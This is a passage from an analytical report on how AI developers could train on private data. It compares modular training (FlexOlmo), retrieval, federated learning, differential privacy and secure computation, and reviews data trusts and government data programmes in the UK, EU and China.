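Here x is the token, M₁ and M₂ are the chosen modules, and the weights w come from the router's totals. The developer can add an owner by adding one module and one list, and remove that owner by deleting both. Removal requires no retraining because no other part of the model learned from that owner's data.

The main comparison used public web text and three separate collections of mathematics, code and educational text:

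| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Average of separately trained models | 39.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| One model trained on all the data together, same compute | 46.3 |
| One model trained on all the data together, twice the compute | 51.5 |

Keeping the data apart did not reduce performance at equal compute, though the jointly trained model was trained on only half as much text in that comparison. With all the text and twice the compute, joint training scored 3.7 points higher.

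The full version had seven modules besides the public one and 37 billion parameters, with 20 billion active for each token. Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model, but their overall average rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of 24%. About half of that rise came from mathematics and code, where the public model was very weak because it had trained on general web text. A developer whose public model is already good at both would probably gain less.

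Training a module is affordable for a large organisation. The public model took three days to train on 512 H100 chips, and each module trained on a twentieth as much text. Allowing for the larger model that an owner has to run during training, a module takes roughly 3,000 chip-hours, or $9,000 at $3 an hour. Owners may find it harder to supply enough text. Each module trained on 50 billion tokens, while the Boston hospital whose records Zhang and colleagues used had 267 million. A model with 20 billion active parameters is also more expensive to use, since it takes nearly three times as much compute per token as the 7-billion-parameter original.

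### How much a module gives away

The owner's text stays with the owner, but the module may have memorised some of it. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it generate ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted |
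|---|---|
| Public model that had never seen the collection | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics module | 0.7% |
| Separate model trained only on the mathematics collection | 1.6% |
| Model deliberately overtrained on a small collection | 60% |

Because the collection was small, its module was trained on it three times, which raises the risk of memorising, so Shi and colleagues regard these rates as a likely upper limit. But an attacker can try more than ten times, and even a rate of 0.7% would expose 7,000 of a million patient letters. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend adding differential privacy, explained below.

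The seven collections were chosen to resemble closed data and included news articles, open-access papers and old Reddit posts. None came from an owner who had refused to share. FlexOlmo has therefore worked technically on stand-in data, but it hasn't shown that a hospital's lawyers would approve the release of a module trained on the hospital's data.

### What the successors changed

Morrison and colleagues, some of whom worked on FlexOlmo, extended the idea to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Their method, BAR, scored 49.1 on their tests, compared with 50.5 for retraining the whole model on everything. Most of the gap was in code, where BAR scored 49.9 and full retraining 59.6. A developer can improve one module without changing the others, so updates take much less compute. However, the starting model lost some of its earlier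 chat ability, with its score falling from 48.9 to 38.7.

BAR also separates each owner's contribution less completely than FlexOlmo does. Freezing the shared layers worked badly in later training, so Morrison and colleagues let each module's training change them and then averaged the results. If an owner withdrew a module, some of its influence would remain in those layers. The router also needs a sample of training data from every field, so private owners would have to hand over some of their data or provide a similar substitute.

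*FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces full modules with smaller, low-rank ones, which store an approximation of how each full module differs from the public one. The smaller modules kept or improved most of FlexOlmo's scores with a third of the memory. Reasoning tasks required larger modules than tasks that need only knowledge.

### What attribution-based control asks for

Federated learning and FlexOlmo let owners keep their records, but an owner may also care how people use the finished model. Trask and Strahm propose attribution-based control (ABC), a standard under which owners must be able to control which predictions their data supports, and users must be able to control which sources contribute to the predictions they receive. OpenMined, the non-profit that Trask leads, adds in *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* that owners should be able to decide how much to contribute to each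 prediction. A medical charity might then let its data support answers about treatment but not about insurance pricing, and a doctor might rely only on peer-reviewed journals.

*AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a position paper from OpenMined, blames copying and addition for data owners' lack of control. The "copy problem" is that owners lose control of their data once it is copied, which makes them reluctant to sell it. The same problem applies to copies of a trained model. The "addition problem" is that training adds many sources' contributions into the same parameters. For example, someone who sees only the total 7 can't tell whether it came from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5, but would see both numbers if they were stored separately. FlexOlmo keeps contributions separate by stacking modules instead of averaging them.

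Trask and Strahm would build ABC from existing parts. To keep sources apart, they would use separate modules or retrieval, in which a model looks up passages when someone asks a question. Secure hardware and encrypted computation would stop others from copying the data. The position paper is more cautious than their essay about whether these parts will fit together. It says researchers still need to test whether a network can separate common knowledge, such as grammar, from knowledge that belongs to particular sources, divide that source-specific knowledge by owner, and combine the pieces efficiently.

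Ordinary mixture-of-experts models don't appear to divide "naturally" into parts that different people could own, contrary to Trask and Strahm's claim. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Cohere's Command A+, a 218-billion-parameter model, by switching off groups of experts, and found little of the specialisation the experts had appeared to have. FlexOlmo's modules are separate because Shi and colleagues trained them separately. A developer can't take an existing model and assign its experts to the owners of the training data.

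### Which systems meet the standard?

| System | Can an owner choose which predictions to support? | Can a user choose the sources? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | No | No |
| Federated learning | No, only whether to join the training | No |
| FlexOlmo with published modules | No, once the module is public | Yes, module by module |
| FlexOlmo with modules under owners' control | Yes, in principle | Yes, module by module |
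| Retrieval from the owner's own server | Yes, document by document | Yes |

Retrieval comes closest to letting a model learn from data that never leaves its owner. The owner's server can refuse a request, log it or charge for it, and the user can see where a passage came from. Retrieval also works well for facts. In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues trained a model called SILO only on text under permissive licences and kept riskier text in a searchable store. Access to the store closed 90% of the performance gap between SILO and a model trained on a less restricted collection.

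The best-known retrieval systems don't separate sources so fully. Trask and Strahm cite RETRO, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched GPT-3 on one large collection of text with one twenty-fifth of the parameters. But DeepMind trained RETRO's parameters on the same text that the model searches. Deleting a document from the database would stop the model from quoting it, but wouldn't remove what the model had learned from it in training.

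With retrieval, a user can still keep a copy of any passage they receive. Retrieval also can't supply patterns that no single passage contains. Comet, a medical model by Waxler and colleagues, relies on patterns across millions of patient histories, and a search for a few similar patients would not reproduce all of them.

Running each module on its owner's server would let owners control their modules, but it could be very slow. FlexOlmo has 32 layers, and its router chooses modules at each one, so a token might need 32 round trips over the internet. At 50 milliseconds per round trip, that is 1.6 seconds per token, or about 13 minutes for an answer of 500 tokens. To avoid this delay, the modules would have to run close together in one data centre, on secure hardware that prevents the data centre's operator from copying them.

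Privacy for users also conflicts with control for owners. Trask and Strahm want owners' machines to process encrypted questions that the owners can't read, so owners couldn't judge whether to support a particular answer. They would have to set rules in advance, such as which kinds of user to serve, and rely on the hardware to enforce them.

### Why tracing and paying for each answer is hard

Trask and Strahm compare ABC to music royalties, which pay a musician each time someone plays a song. A streaming service can count plays, but nobody can simply count how much each source contributed to a model's sentence once the sources' knowledge is blended into shared parameters.

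A developer that kept its training data can measure exactly how a source affects a model's answer by retraining the model without that source and comparing the answers. This takes a full training run for each source. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They calculate how slightly changing the weight of a training passage would shift the model's parameters, and therefore its answer. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

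The estimates don't always identify the source that a reader would credit. In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google searched 160 billion tokens of training text for the passages that most influenced an 8-billion-parameter model's statements of fact. Their method found passages that changed the answer more reliably than earlier methods did, but a keyword search was still better at finding passages that contained the fact. A passage can evidently influence an answer without stating the fact, perhaps by reinforcing a name or a sentence pattern. Ai2's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, finds training documents that share exact phrases with an answer instead of estimating influence. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds, but a match doesn't prove that the model learned from that document.

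Even perfect tracing wouldn't settle who should be paid. Suppose two newspapers report the same fact. If the developer removes either one, the other still supplies the answer, so a rule that pays for the difference each source makes would pay neither. The Shapley value, a standard solution from game theory, averages each source's contribution over every combination of the others and would split the payment equally. But with 20 owners there are more than a million combinations, and each would need its own training run.

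FlexOlmo makes this calculation much easier. Its seven private modules allow only 128 combinations, and a developer can test each by switching modules off. The results would give a fair basis for dividing a subscription fee among a few large owners, but not for dividing one owner's share among the thousands of people whose writing went into a module.

### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. The guarantee compares training with and without the record. For any possible result,

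P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about the record from the model. The other constant, δ, allows for a tiny chance that the limit fails. At ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so someone who put the chance that a record was in the training set at 50% could raise that estimate to at most 88%, however much they tested the model.

To achieve this, the training software limits how much each example can change the parameters, then adds random noise to the combined change. The noise hides what the model would learn from only one example, while patterns that appear in many examples survive. Very large batches help because the same amount of noise is then smaller relative to the combined change.

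Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with 1 billion parameters, shows the price. Google trained it from scratch with ε at most 2 and found no detectable memorisation when it prompted the model with the openings of training passages. These are its approximate scores beside those of Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without such protection:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Guessing |
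|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11% | 40% | near 0% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 26% | 38% | 25% |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 68% | 74% | 50% |

Google said VaultGemma was about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. It lost most of the general knowledge but kept much of the everyday sense. That fits OpenMined's proposal to use differential privacy as a filter that keeps common knowledge in the shared parameters and leaves each source's facts to retrieval. Because such a filter removes rare facts, it would be a poor way to learn from a collection valued for them, such as one company's repair records.

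The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Patient histories in Comet's data average about 1,300 tokens, so one person's history could span two sequences. For two sequences together, ε doubles to 4, and the bound rises from 7.4 to 55. If thousands of emails mention the same affair, the guarantee hardly protects it.

Owners can avoid much of the loss of accuracy by starting with a model trained on public text and applying differential privacy only when they adapt it. In 2021, Da Yu and colleagues adapted the language model RoBERTa-Large to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 87.8% with differential privacy (ε = 6.7) and 90.2% without it. The model had to learn only a narrow task from the private data, which is much easier than learning new facts.

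### Is the overhead really comparable to HTTPS?

Trask and Strahm say that the overhead of these privacy technologies is "comparable to what we already accept for HTTPS", the encryption that protects web pages on their way to a browser. When Google turned on HTTPS for all Gmail users in 2010, it took up less than 1% of the servers' processing power. The technologies in ABC range from nearly that cheap to wildly more expensive:

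| Technology | Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Answering questions on one H100 chip | Usually under 7% |
| Secure hardware | Training on four chips | 8 times as long on average |
| Secure aggregation | Adding up owners' updates | Under 2 times the traffic |
| Multi-party computation | Running a 7-billion-parameter model | About 5 minutes per token |
| Homomorphic encryption | Running a 110-million-parameter model on 128 tokens | 10 minutes |

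Secure hardware decrypts data only inside a protected part of the chip, which the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the chip. The slowdown almost vanishes for large models that compute for a long time on little input, so the comparison with HTTPS is fair for them.

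Training is different because the chips must constantly exchange updates and encrypt each exchange. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) measured the eightfold slowdown, and the worst case was more than 40-fold. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips encrypt traffic between chips in hardware, which should remove much of this slowdown. Current secure processors are also vulnerable to attack. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to steal the processors' secret keys. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, but data centre staff can have that access, so the attack is still a risk for a data owner who doesn't trust the data centre.

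Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, so nobody has to trust the hardware. In *THOR* (2024), running a small model called BERT this way took 10 minutes. An ordinary graphics chip does the same calculation without encryption in a few thousandths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster. If training slowed down as much, a FlexOlmo module would cost about $900 million instead of $9,000. Multi-party computation splits the data among several computers so that none has all of it. It takes 5 minutes per token, which is also far too slow for everyday use.

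Trask and Strahm's essay mentions homomorphic encryption mainly as a way to combine pieces that owners have already trained. This requires little more than addition, which takes relatively little computation under encryption, and secure aggregation can do it too. Their claim is therefore reasonable for adding updates and for running models on secure hardware, but it is wrong by several orders of magnitude for running or training a whole model under encryption.

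### Which scheme suits which data

Retrieval needs no new science and suits documents in which a passage contains the answer, such as news archives, manuals and scientific papers. The owner can update or withdraw a document at any time and charge for each request.

Modules suit a few large owners that have plenty of distinctive text and a moderate need for secrecy, such as publishers or software companies. Owners could earn money from their modules only if they kept control of them, because a published module is easy to copy.

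Federated learning is the better choice when many owners hold the same kind of record and none has enough alone. This is true of hospital records and bank payments, and the models trained on them are small enough for federated learning to be practical. An uncompressed update for a model with 1 billion parameters, the size of the largest Comet, would be about 4 gigabytes and take 13 seconds to send over a 2.5-gigabit connection. With millions of patients, differential privacy should also reduce accuracy less, because the patterns worth learning appear in many records.

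Workplace emails and messages are the hardest case. The same secrets recur across many messages, and much of the value is in details that differential privacy would obscure. Secure hardware can hide the messages during training, but it does not stop the finished model from repeating them.

No developer has publicly reported using any of these schemes to train a leading general model on private data. The largest internet-wide run used public text, FlexOlmo's closed collections were stand-ins for private data, and VaultGemma is a thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model. Nobody has shown all the parts of ABC working together, even at a small scale. The records company Epic could run a useful test without new data by dividing the pooled records in Cosmos by owner, training Comet by federated learning with and without differential privacy, and measuring how much accuracy each step loses.

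## Which institutions could open data that owners will not sell?

People and organisations share more data when a body they trust decides who may use it and for what. It can allow one use of the data without selling a copy, so owners keep more control. Secure research environments for health records have done the most to open private data. Data trusts and cooperatives have stayed small. Government programmes have large budgets or large amounts of data, but have so far shown little evidence of improving AI models.

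The main models divide control and payment differently:

| Model | Who holds the data | Who decides on its use | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | The original holder or the trust | Trustees, who must act for the members | Members or a shared cause |
| Data cooperative | The cooperative | Members | The cooperative, or its members |
| Secure research environment | A public body or charity | An access committee | Usually only the host, through fees |
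| European data space | Each owner | Each owner, under shared rules | Owners who charge |
| Chinese data exchange | The seller | The seller, under state supervision | The seller |
| Library or open-data portal | The library or agency | The library or agency, within copyright and privacy law | Usually nobody |

### Why data trusts and cooperatives stay small

In a legal trust, trustees manage property for other people and must put those people's interests first. Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, proposed in 2019 letting people pool their rights over personal data in such a trust. Trustees would use the members' combined rights to bargain with companies. People could choose among many trusts, because some people would want to support medical research while others would prefer to earn money or share very little.

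Data owners who bargain together could avoid sales like the earlier one, in which two colleagues each accepted a low price because the other's data would expose them anyway. A trustee acting for both would have refused any offer below $200, the full harm from the sale. The data was worth less than that to the company, so there would have been no sale.

Data trust pilots have been modest. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran three in 2019, on city services, food waste and the illegal wildlife trade. The Data Trusts Initiative later funded three more. One of them explored a trust for patients who had opted out of sharing their medical records, because some might object to the people in charge rather than to research itself. None of these pilots appears to have become a regular supplier of training data.

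Part of the problem is legal. The GDPR gives people a right to move their data to another organisation, but only if they provided the data themselves and the holder processes it with their consent or under a contract. Hospitals usually rely on other legal grounds, so a trustee usually can't use this right to collect patients' files.

In a cooperative, unlike a trust, the members own the organisation and vote on its rules. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets members store health data in personal accounts and choose which studies may use it. It doesn't pay them for sharing, so that money won't influence their choice.

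Cooperatives also need many members. Each FlexOlmo module was trained on 50 billion tokens, so if every member contributed a million tokens of emails and messages, a cooperative would need 50,000 members to train one module. At the price Google paid for Spirit Airlines' files, each member would receive a single payment of about $80, before the cooperative paid for lawyers and security. Health records are even shorter. A million patients with 1,300 tokens each would supply less than 1% of the training data for the medical model Comet.

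### Training on health records inside a secure environment

Secure research environments avoid this recruitment problem because a health service already has the records. Approved researchers analyse de-identified records on the host's computers, and staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, which covers the GP records of most people in England, is stricter. Researchers write their programs using made-up data, and the platform runs the programs on the real records without showing them to anyone. It also publishes a log of every run.

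NHS England has applied such rules to an AI model trained in its secure environment. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained the model, Foresight, to predict events in patients' histories, using about 10 billion events from 57 million people. They could use Foresight only for research on COVID-19, and both the records and the trained model had to stay in the environment. Keeping the model there makes sense because staff can check a table of death rates for anything that identifies a patient, but they can't check billions of parameters that way.

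NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after doctors' representatives objected. GPs had supplied the records for pandemic research, and the representatives said nobody had told them the records would be used to train an AI model. The dispute was about whether the original permission covered this use. No one had reported a leak, and better encryption couldn't have settled the dispute.

Some models could safely leave the data host after testing. GRAIMatter, a British research project, recommended in 2022 that hosts attack a trained model to see whether it reveals whose records it was trained on, and bind the recipient by contract. Moving a model lets researchers test it on data held elsewhere. Researchers trained Delphi-2M on records from 400,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research collection, then tested it with unchanged parameters on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark.

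The EU will require this kind of access to many health records. Most of the research rules in its European Health Data Space apply from March 2029, and they permit using the data to train algorithms. Users will work in secure environments and may download only non-personal data, so they will be able to take a model out only if no one could extract personal data from it. Patients can opt out, and the law bans using the data to set insurance terms or target advertisements.

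### What the UK has opened

The UK has budgeted over £100 million for its National Data Library, according to the government's January progress update, *National Data Library* (2026). techUK's *Government plans to maximise public sector data* (2026) reports that the original aim was to identify five high-impact public datasets for AI research and development.

The library that opened in June 2026 is much less ambitious. It is a redesign of data.gov.uk, the government's open-data website since 2010. In *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, Ian Murray, the digital minister, tells O'Malley it is "essentially the top skin for what we've already got". Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026) reports that the library offered only non-personal, aggregated data at launch. The Government Digital Service's *About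 the National Data Library* lists curated collections, a manual for officials and the old directory, whose errors staff were still fixing.

Even data that anyone can open may be hard to use. The ODI built a prototype with more than 100,000 public datasets, which exposed gaps in their quality and accessibility, Horton reports in *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI* (2026). Two of the government's pilot projects will explore how to prepare data for AI, one with legal data from the National Archives and the other with weather data. Responsibility for the National Data Library has since moved to another department, and the library's outside advisory group closed in September, according to the UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026).

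Government departments share little data partly because officials see sharing as risky and have little incentive to do it. Global Government Forum interviewed 12 of the UK's most senior civil servants, and several agreed that these factors usually matter more than the law. Officials who share a file may be blamed if it leaks, but they rarely have to answer for research that couldn't happen because they withheld one.

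Owners will share data when the purpose is narrow and useful to them, as the National Underground Asset Register shows. More than 600 public and private owners of pipes and cables contribute to one secure map, which the government credits with over £400 million of economic growth a year. Each owner benefits when builders avoid its pipes and cables, but a company that contributes its files to a general AI model can expect no direct return.

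The largest British project is the Health Data Research Service, a planned single secure access point for health datasets across the country. The government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, have committed up to £600 million to it. It should begin work by the end of December 2026 and be fully operational in December 2030. If it allows model training, it will matter far more to AI than the National Data Library does today.

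### Europe's data spaces

Each of the EU's data spaces connects data owners in one field, such as health or manufacturing, through common rules and software, while each owner keeps its own data. The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) would link these spaces to AI developers. GÉANT's *The EU digital package* (2025) says that new Data Labs will connect the spaces to the EU's AI Factories, which provide computing power. The labs are to pool and label data and replace names with codes.

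Luxinnovation, Luxembourg's innovation agency, puts the investment in expanding the data spaces at around €100 million, roughly the value of the data deals that one American company, Protege, handled in the first eight months of 2026. February slides from DZS (2026), a Czech education agency, list what the Data Labs can do "depending on available budget". In September, the European Commission promised in its *State of the Union 2026* (2026) to present further initiatives for health, transport, food, manufacturing, defence and space in November. The EU doesn't seem to have published a total for the datasets these efforts have delivered.

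On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed on a position that would loosen the rules on personal data and open it to AI training, while protecting trade secrets (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The European Parliament must still agree to any change in the law. Looser rules could release more data than the data spaces do, but people would have less say over their personal data, even though companies would keep control of their trade secrets.

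### China's 120,000 datasets

China reports by far the largest numbers. According to Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), the country had over 1,565 petabytes (1.565 million terabytes) of such datasets at the end of June 2026. *Databases Centralized for AI Development* (Hoffman, 2026) gives the total a year earlier as about 35,000 datasets and 400 petabytes.

These totals are a poor measure of the supply of text. The average dataset is about 13 terabytes, which would be more than 3 trillion tokens if it were all text. Most of the volume must therefore be images, video, sensor readings and other large files. Xinhua doesn't report how many developers use the datasets or how much their models have improved. Some of the growth may come from agencies registering collections they already had.

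In June 2026, China's National Data Administration issued a plan to build datasets by the end of 2028 in 19 sectors, including farming, health care and public security, and in five newer fields such as robotics. The draft, translated in CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), specifies only "a number of" datasets, so it would be hard to show that the plan had failed. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) finds the final version weaker than the draft and suggests that officials are struggling with intellectual property.

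China also wants owners to earn money from their data. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026) describes efforts to build agreement that users should pay for data. Owners can already sell through state-supervised exchanges, the first of which opened in Guiyang in 2014. The National Data Administration's *可信数据空间发展行动计划（2024—2028年）* (2024) calls for more than 100 "trusted data spaces" by 2028.

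An owner who trusts the state with its data must accept a great deal of state control. Hoffman notes that exchanges log transactions and must give data to security agencies on demand. The official definition of a high-quality dataset includes a "correct" viewpoint, and the standards exclude content that violates "socialist core values". These content rules would hardly affect machine-tool readings, but they could badly distort a collection on history or law. The plan also does little to open the everyday Chinese text on private platforms, and Stan reports that publishers are adding bans on AI training.

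### Libraries and openly licensed text

Libraries can release old books without negotiating because the copyright has expired. Harvard's million volumes and Common Corpus, described earlier, are the main examples. The Common Pile, a 2025 collection led by the research group EleutherAI, contains 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. With similar training compute, 7-billion-parameter models trained on it did about as well as the same-size versions of Meta's Llama 1 and 2, which were released in 2023. They do not match the leading models of 2026.

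HathiTrust lets researchers analyse books still in copyright in a secure environment, from which they can take results but not the text. Norway's National Library tested how much such material helps Norwegian language models, and in 2024 Javier de la Rosa and colleagues found that copyrighted books and newspapers improved the models, while fiction may have made them worse. For smaller languages, a national library could make more difference than any of the general data programmes if it can agree terms with authors and publishers.

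### Would an ARPANET for data work?

Trask and Strahm want the US government to build a network for attribution-based control (ABC), which lets data owners choose which AI predictions their data supports. Their precedent is ARPANET, the military-funded research network that led to the internet. They argue that AI companies have little reason to build shared infrastructure, as was true of computer and telephone companies in ARPANET's time.

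Their proposal divides the work among three agencies:

- DARPA, the defence research agency that funded ARPANET, would have a small team assemble the existing technologies and test a working system.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF) would subsidise early adopters, perhaps through its programme that gives researchers access to AI computing. Institutions would have to adopt ABC throughout in return.
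- NIST, the US standards agency, would develop technical standards and promote them abroad.

None of the three appears to have announced an ABC programme, but there is related work. DARPA has funded chips for homomorphic encryption since 2021, and NIST published guidance on differential privacy in 2025. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, the Department of Energy is to connect scientific datasets with supercomputers and AI. This could open a lot of research data, but it doesn't let a hospital or bank control individual predictions.

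The history supports part of the analogy. Many researchers didn't want to share their computers over ARPANET, and ARPA overcame their reluctance because it was paying for their work. NSF has similar influence over universities, including some with hospitals, but very little over Visa or a car manufacturer.

Sharing data is also riskier than sharing a computer. A university on ARPANET lost little by lending spare computing time, and each new site made the network more useful to everyone, but a bank that contributes its loan records may help a rival take its customers. ABC is meant to prevent this, but nobody has shown that its parts work together, whereas ARPANET's engineers could test whether a message arrived.

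Standards are another weak point. In the late 1980s, NIST backed the OSI networking standards, and starting in 1990, federal agencies had to ask for them when buying equipment. TCP/IP, the internet's standard, won anyway because people were already using it successfully. NIST would therefore do better to wait until someone has built a working ABC system before backing a standard for it.

The internet also took about 26 years to go from the first ARPANET connections in 1969 to being fully commercial in 1995. A programme that slow would come too late to prevent the shortage of public text that Villalobos and colleagues expect by 2032. The DARPA demonstration is still worth funding, because it would be cheap compared with a national network and would test the claim that the rest depends on. Trask and Strahm have an interest in the outcome, because both work at OpenMined, which develops this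 kind of technology.

### Trust, consent and security

Public bodies have often lost the trust that these schemes need. In 2017, the UK's privacy regulator found that a London hospital trust had broken the law when it gave Google DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients. In 2021, the NHS planned a new collection of GP records in England. More than a million people opted out within about a month, and the government postponed the collection indefinitely. Public logs and narrow purposes can help. In 2021, three citizens' juries supported OpenSAFELY, which had both, more strongly than two other uses of health data in the pandemic.

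Not opting out is weak consent, because many people never hear that they have a choice. But requiring people to opt in produces a small and unrepresentative sample. UK Biobank invited about 9 million people, and only 5.5% joined. They were healthier and better off than average, and a model trained on their data may work worse for the people who most need care. For health research, a well-publicised opt-out with strict limits on how the data is used seems the better compromise. An opt-out is harder to defend for a commercial chatbot, because nobody can list all its uses in advance.

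A single access point also gives attackers a single target. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims, exposed data on about 190 million people. Hosts can reduce this risk by leaving records where they are and running programs there, as OpenSAFELY does.

Large companies may gain the most from data that governments open, because they have the most computing power. Anyone, including foreign AI developers, can reuse most of the UK's National Data Library. But if public bodies keep the leading developers out altogether, the data can't improve the most widely used models. The UK is trying to help smaller users by offering public computing power alongside large datasets. Genomics England's secure cloud platform gives researchers genetic data and the computing power to analyse it, and the government plans to link its Isambard-AI supercomputer to a new data facility.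 The government says it is also testing how museums could license their digitised collections to AI developers.

Governments can also become dependent on their suppliers. The ODI's *Clause and effect* reports that the UK will keep the American software company Palantir until 2029 on a £330 million contract to link NHS data. Critics object to its work for US immigration enforcement and the Israeli military, but ministers say they need another two years to find British replacements.

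### Should control over data be democratic?

Kasy (2026) argues in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* that neither individual consent nor ownership can deal with the harms of AI, because a model learns patterns rather than facts about one person. If 10,000 volunteers let an insurer study their health records under perfect privacy protection, the insurer could still learn which shopping habits predict diabetes and refuse to cover other people with those habits. Withdrawing one volunteer's record would change almost nothing, so no volunteer has much reason to refuse, and people who never shared anything are harmed.

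Kasy concludes that people affected by AI decisions should help choose the systems' goals. Randomly selected citizens could study a question and decide, as a jury does. Under liquid democracy, everyone could vote on a question or pass their vote to someone they trust.

This is a serious objection to ABC, which gives control to data owners and users, because the person refused insurance may be neither. Data trusts have the same gap, because trustees owe their duty to members. Kasy goes too far in writing that differential privacy can leave later decisions unaffected. VaultGemma lost most of its general knowledge under differential privacy, although Kasy's claim may be true of common patterns in large datasets.

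Collective control also has problems. Citizens' panels would be too slow to approve every dataset, and it is often unclear whom a general-purpose model affects. State control, as in China's system, needn't give the public any say. Panels would work better for setting broad limits that access committees then apply. The EU's elected parliament and national governments adopted a limit of this kind when they banned the use of shared health data to set insurance terms. The ban protects people whether or not their own records are in the data.
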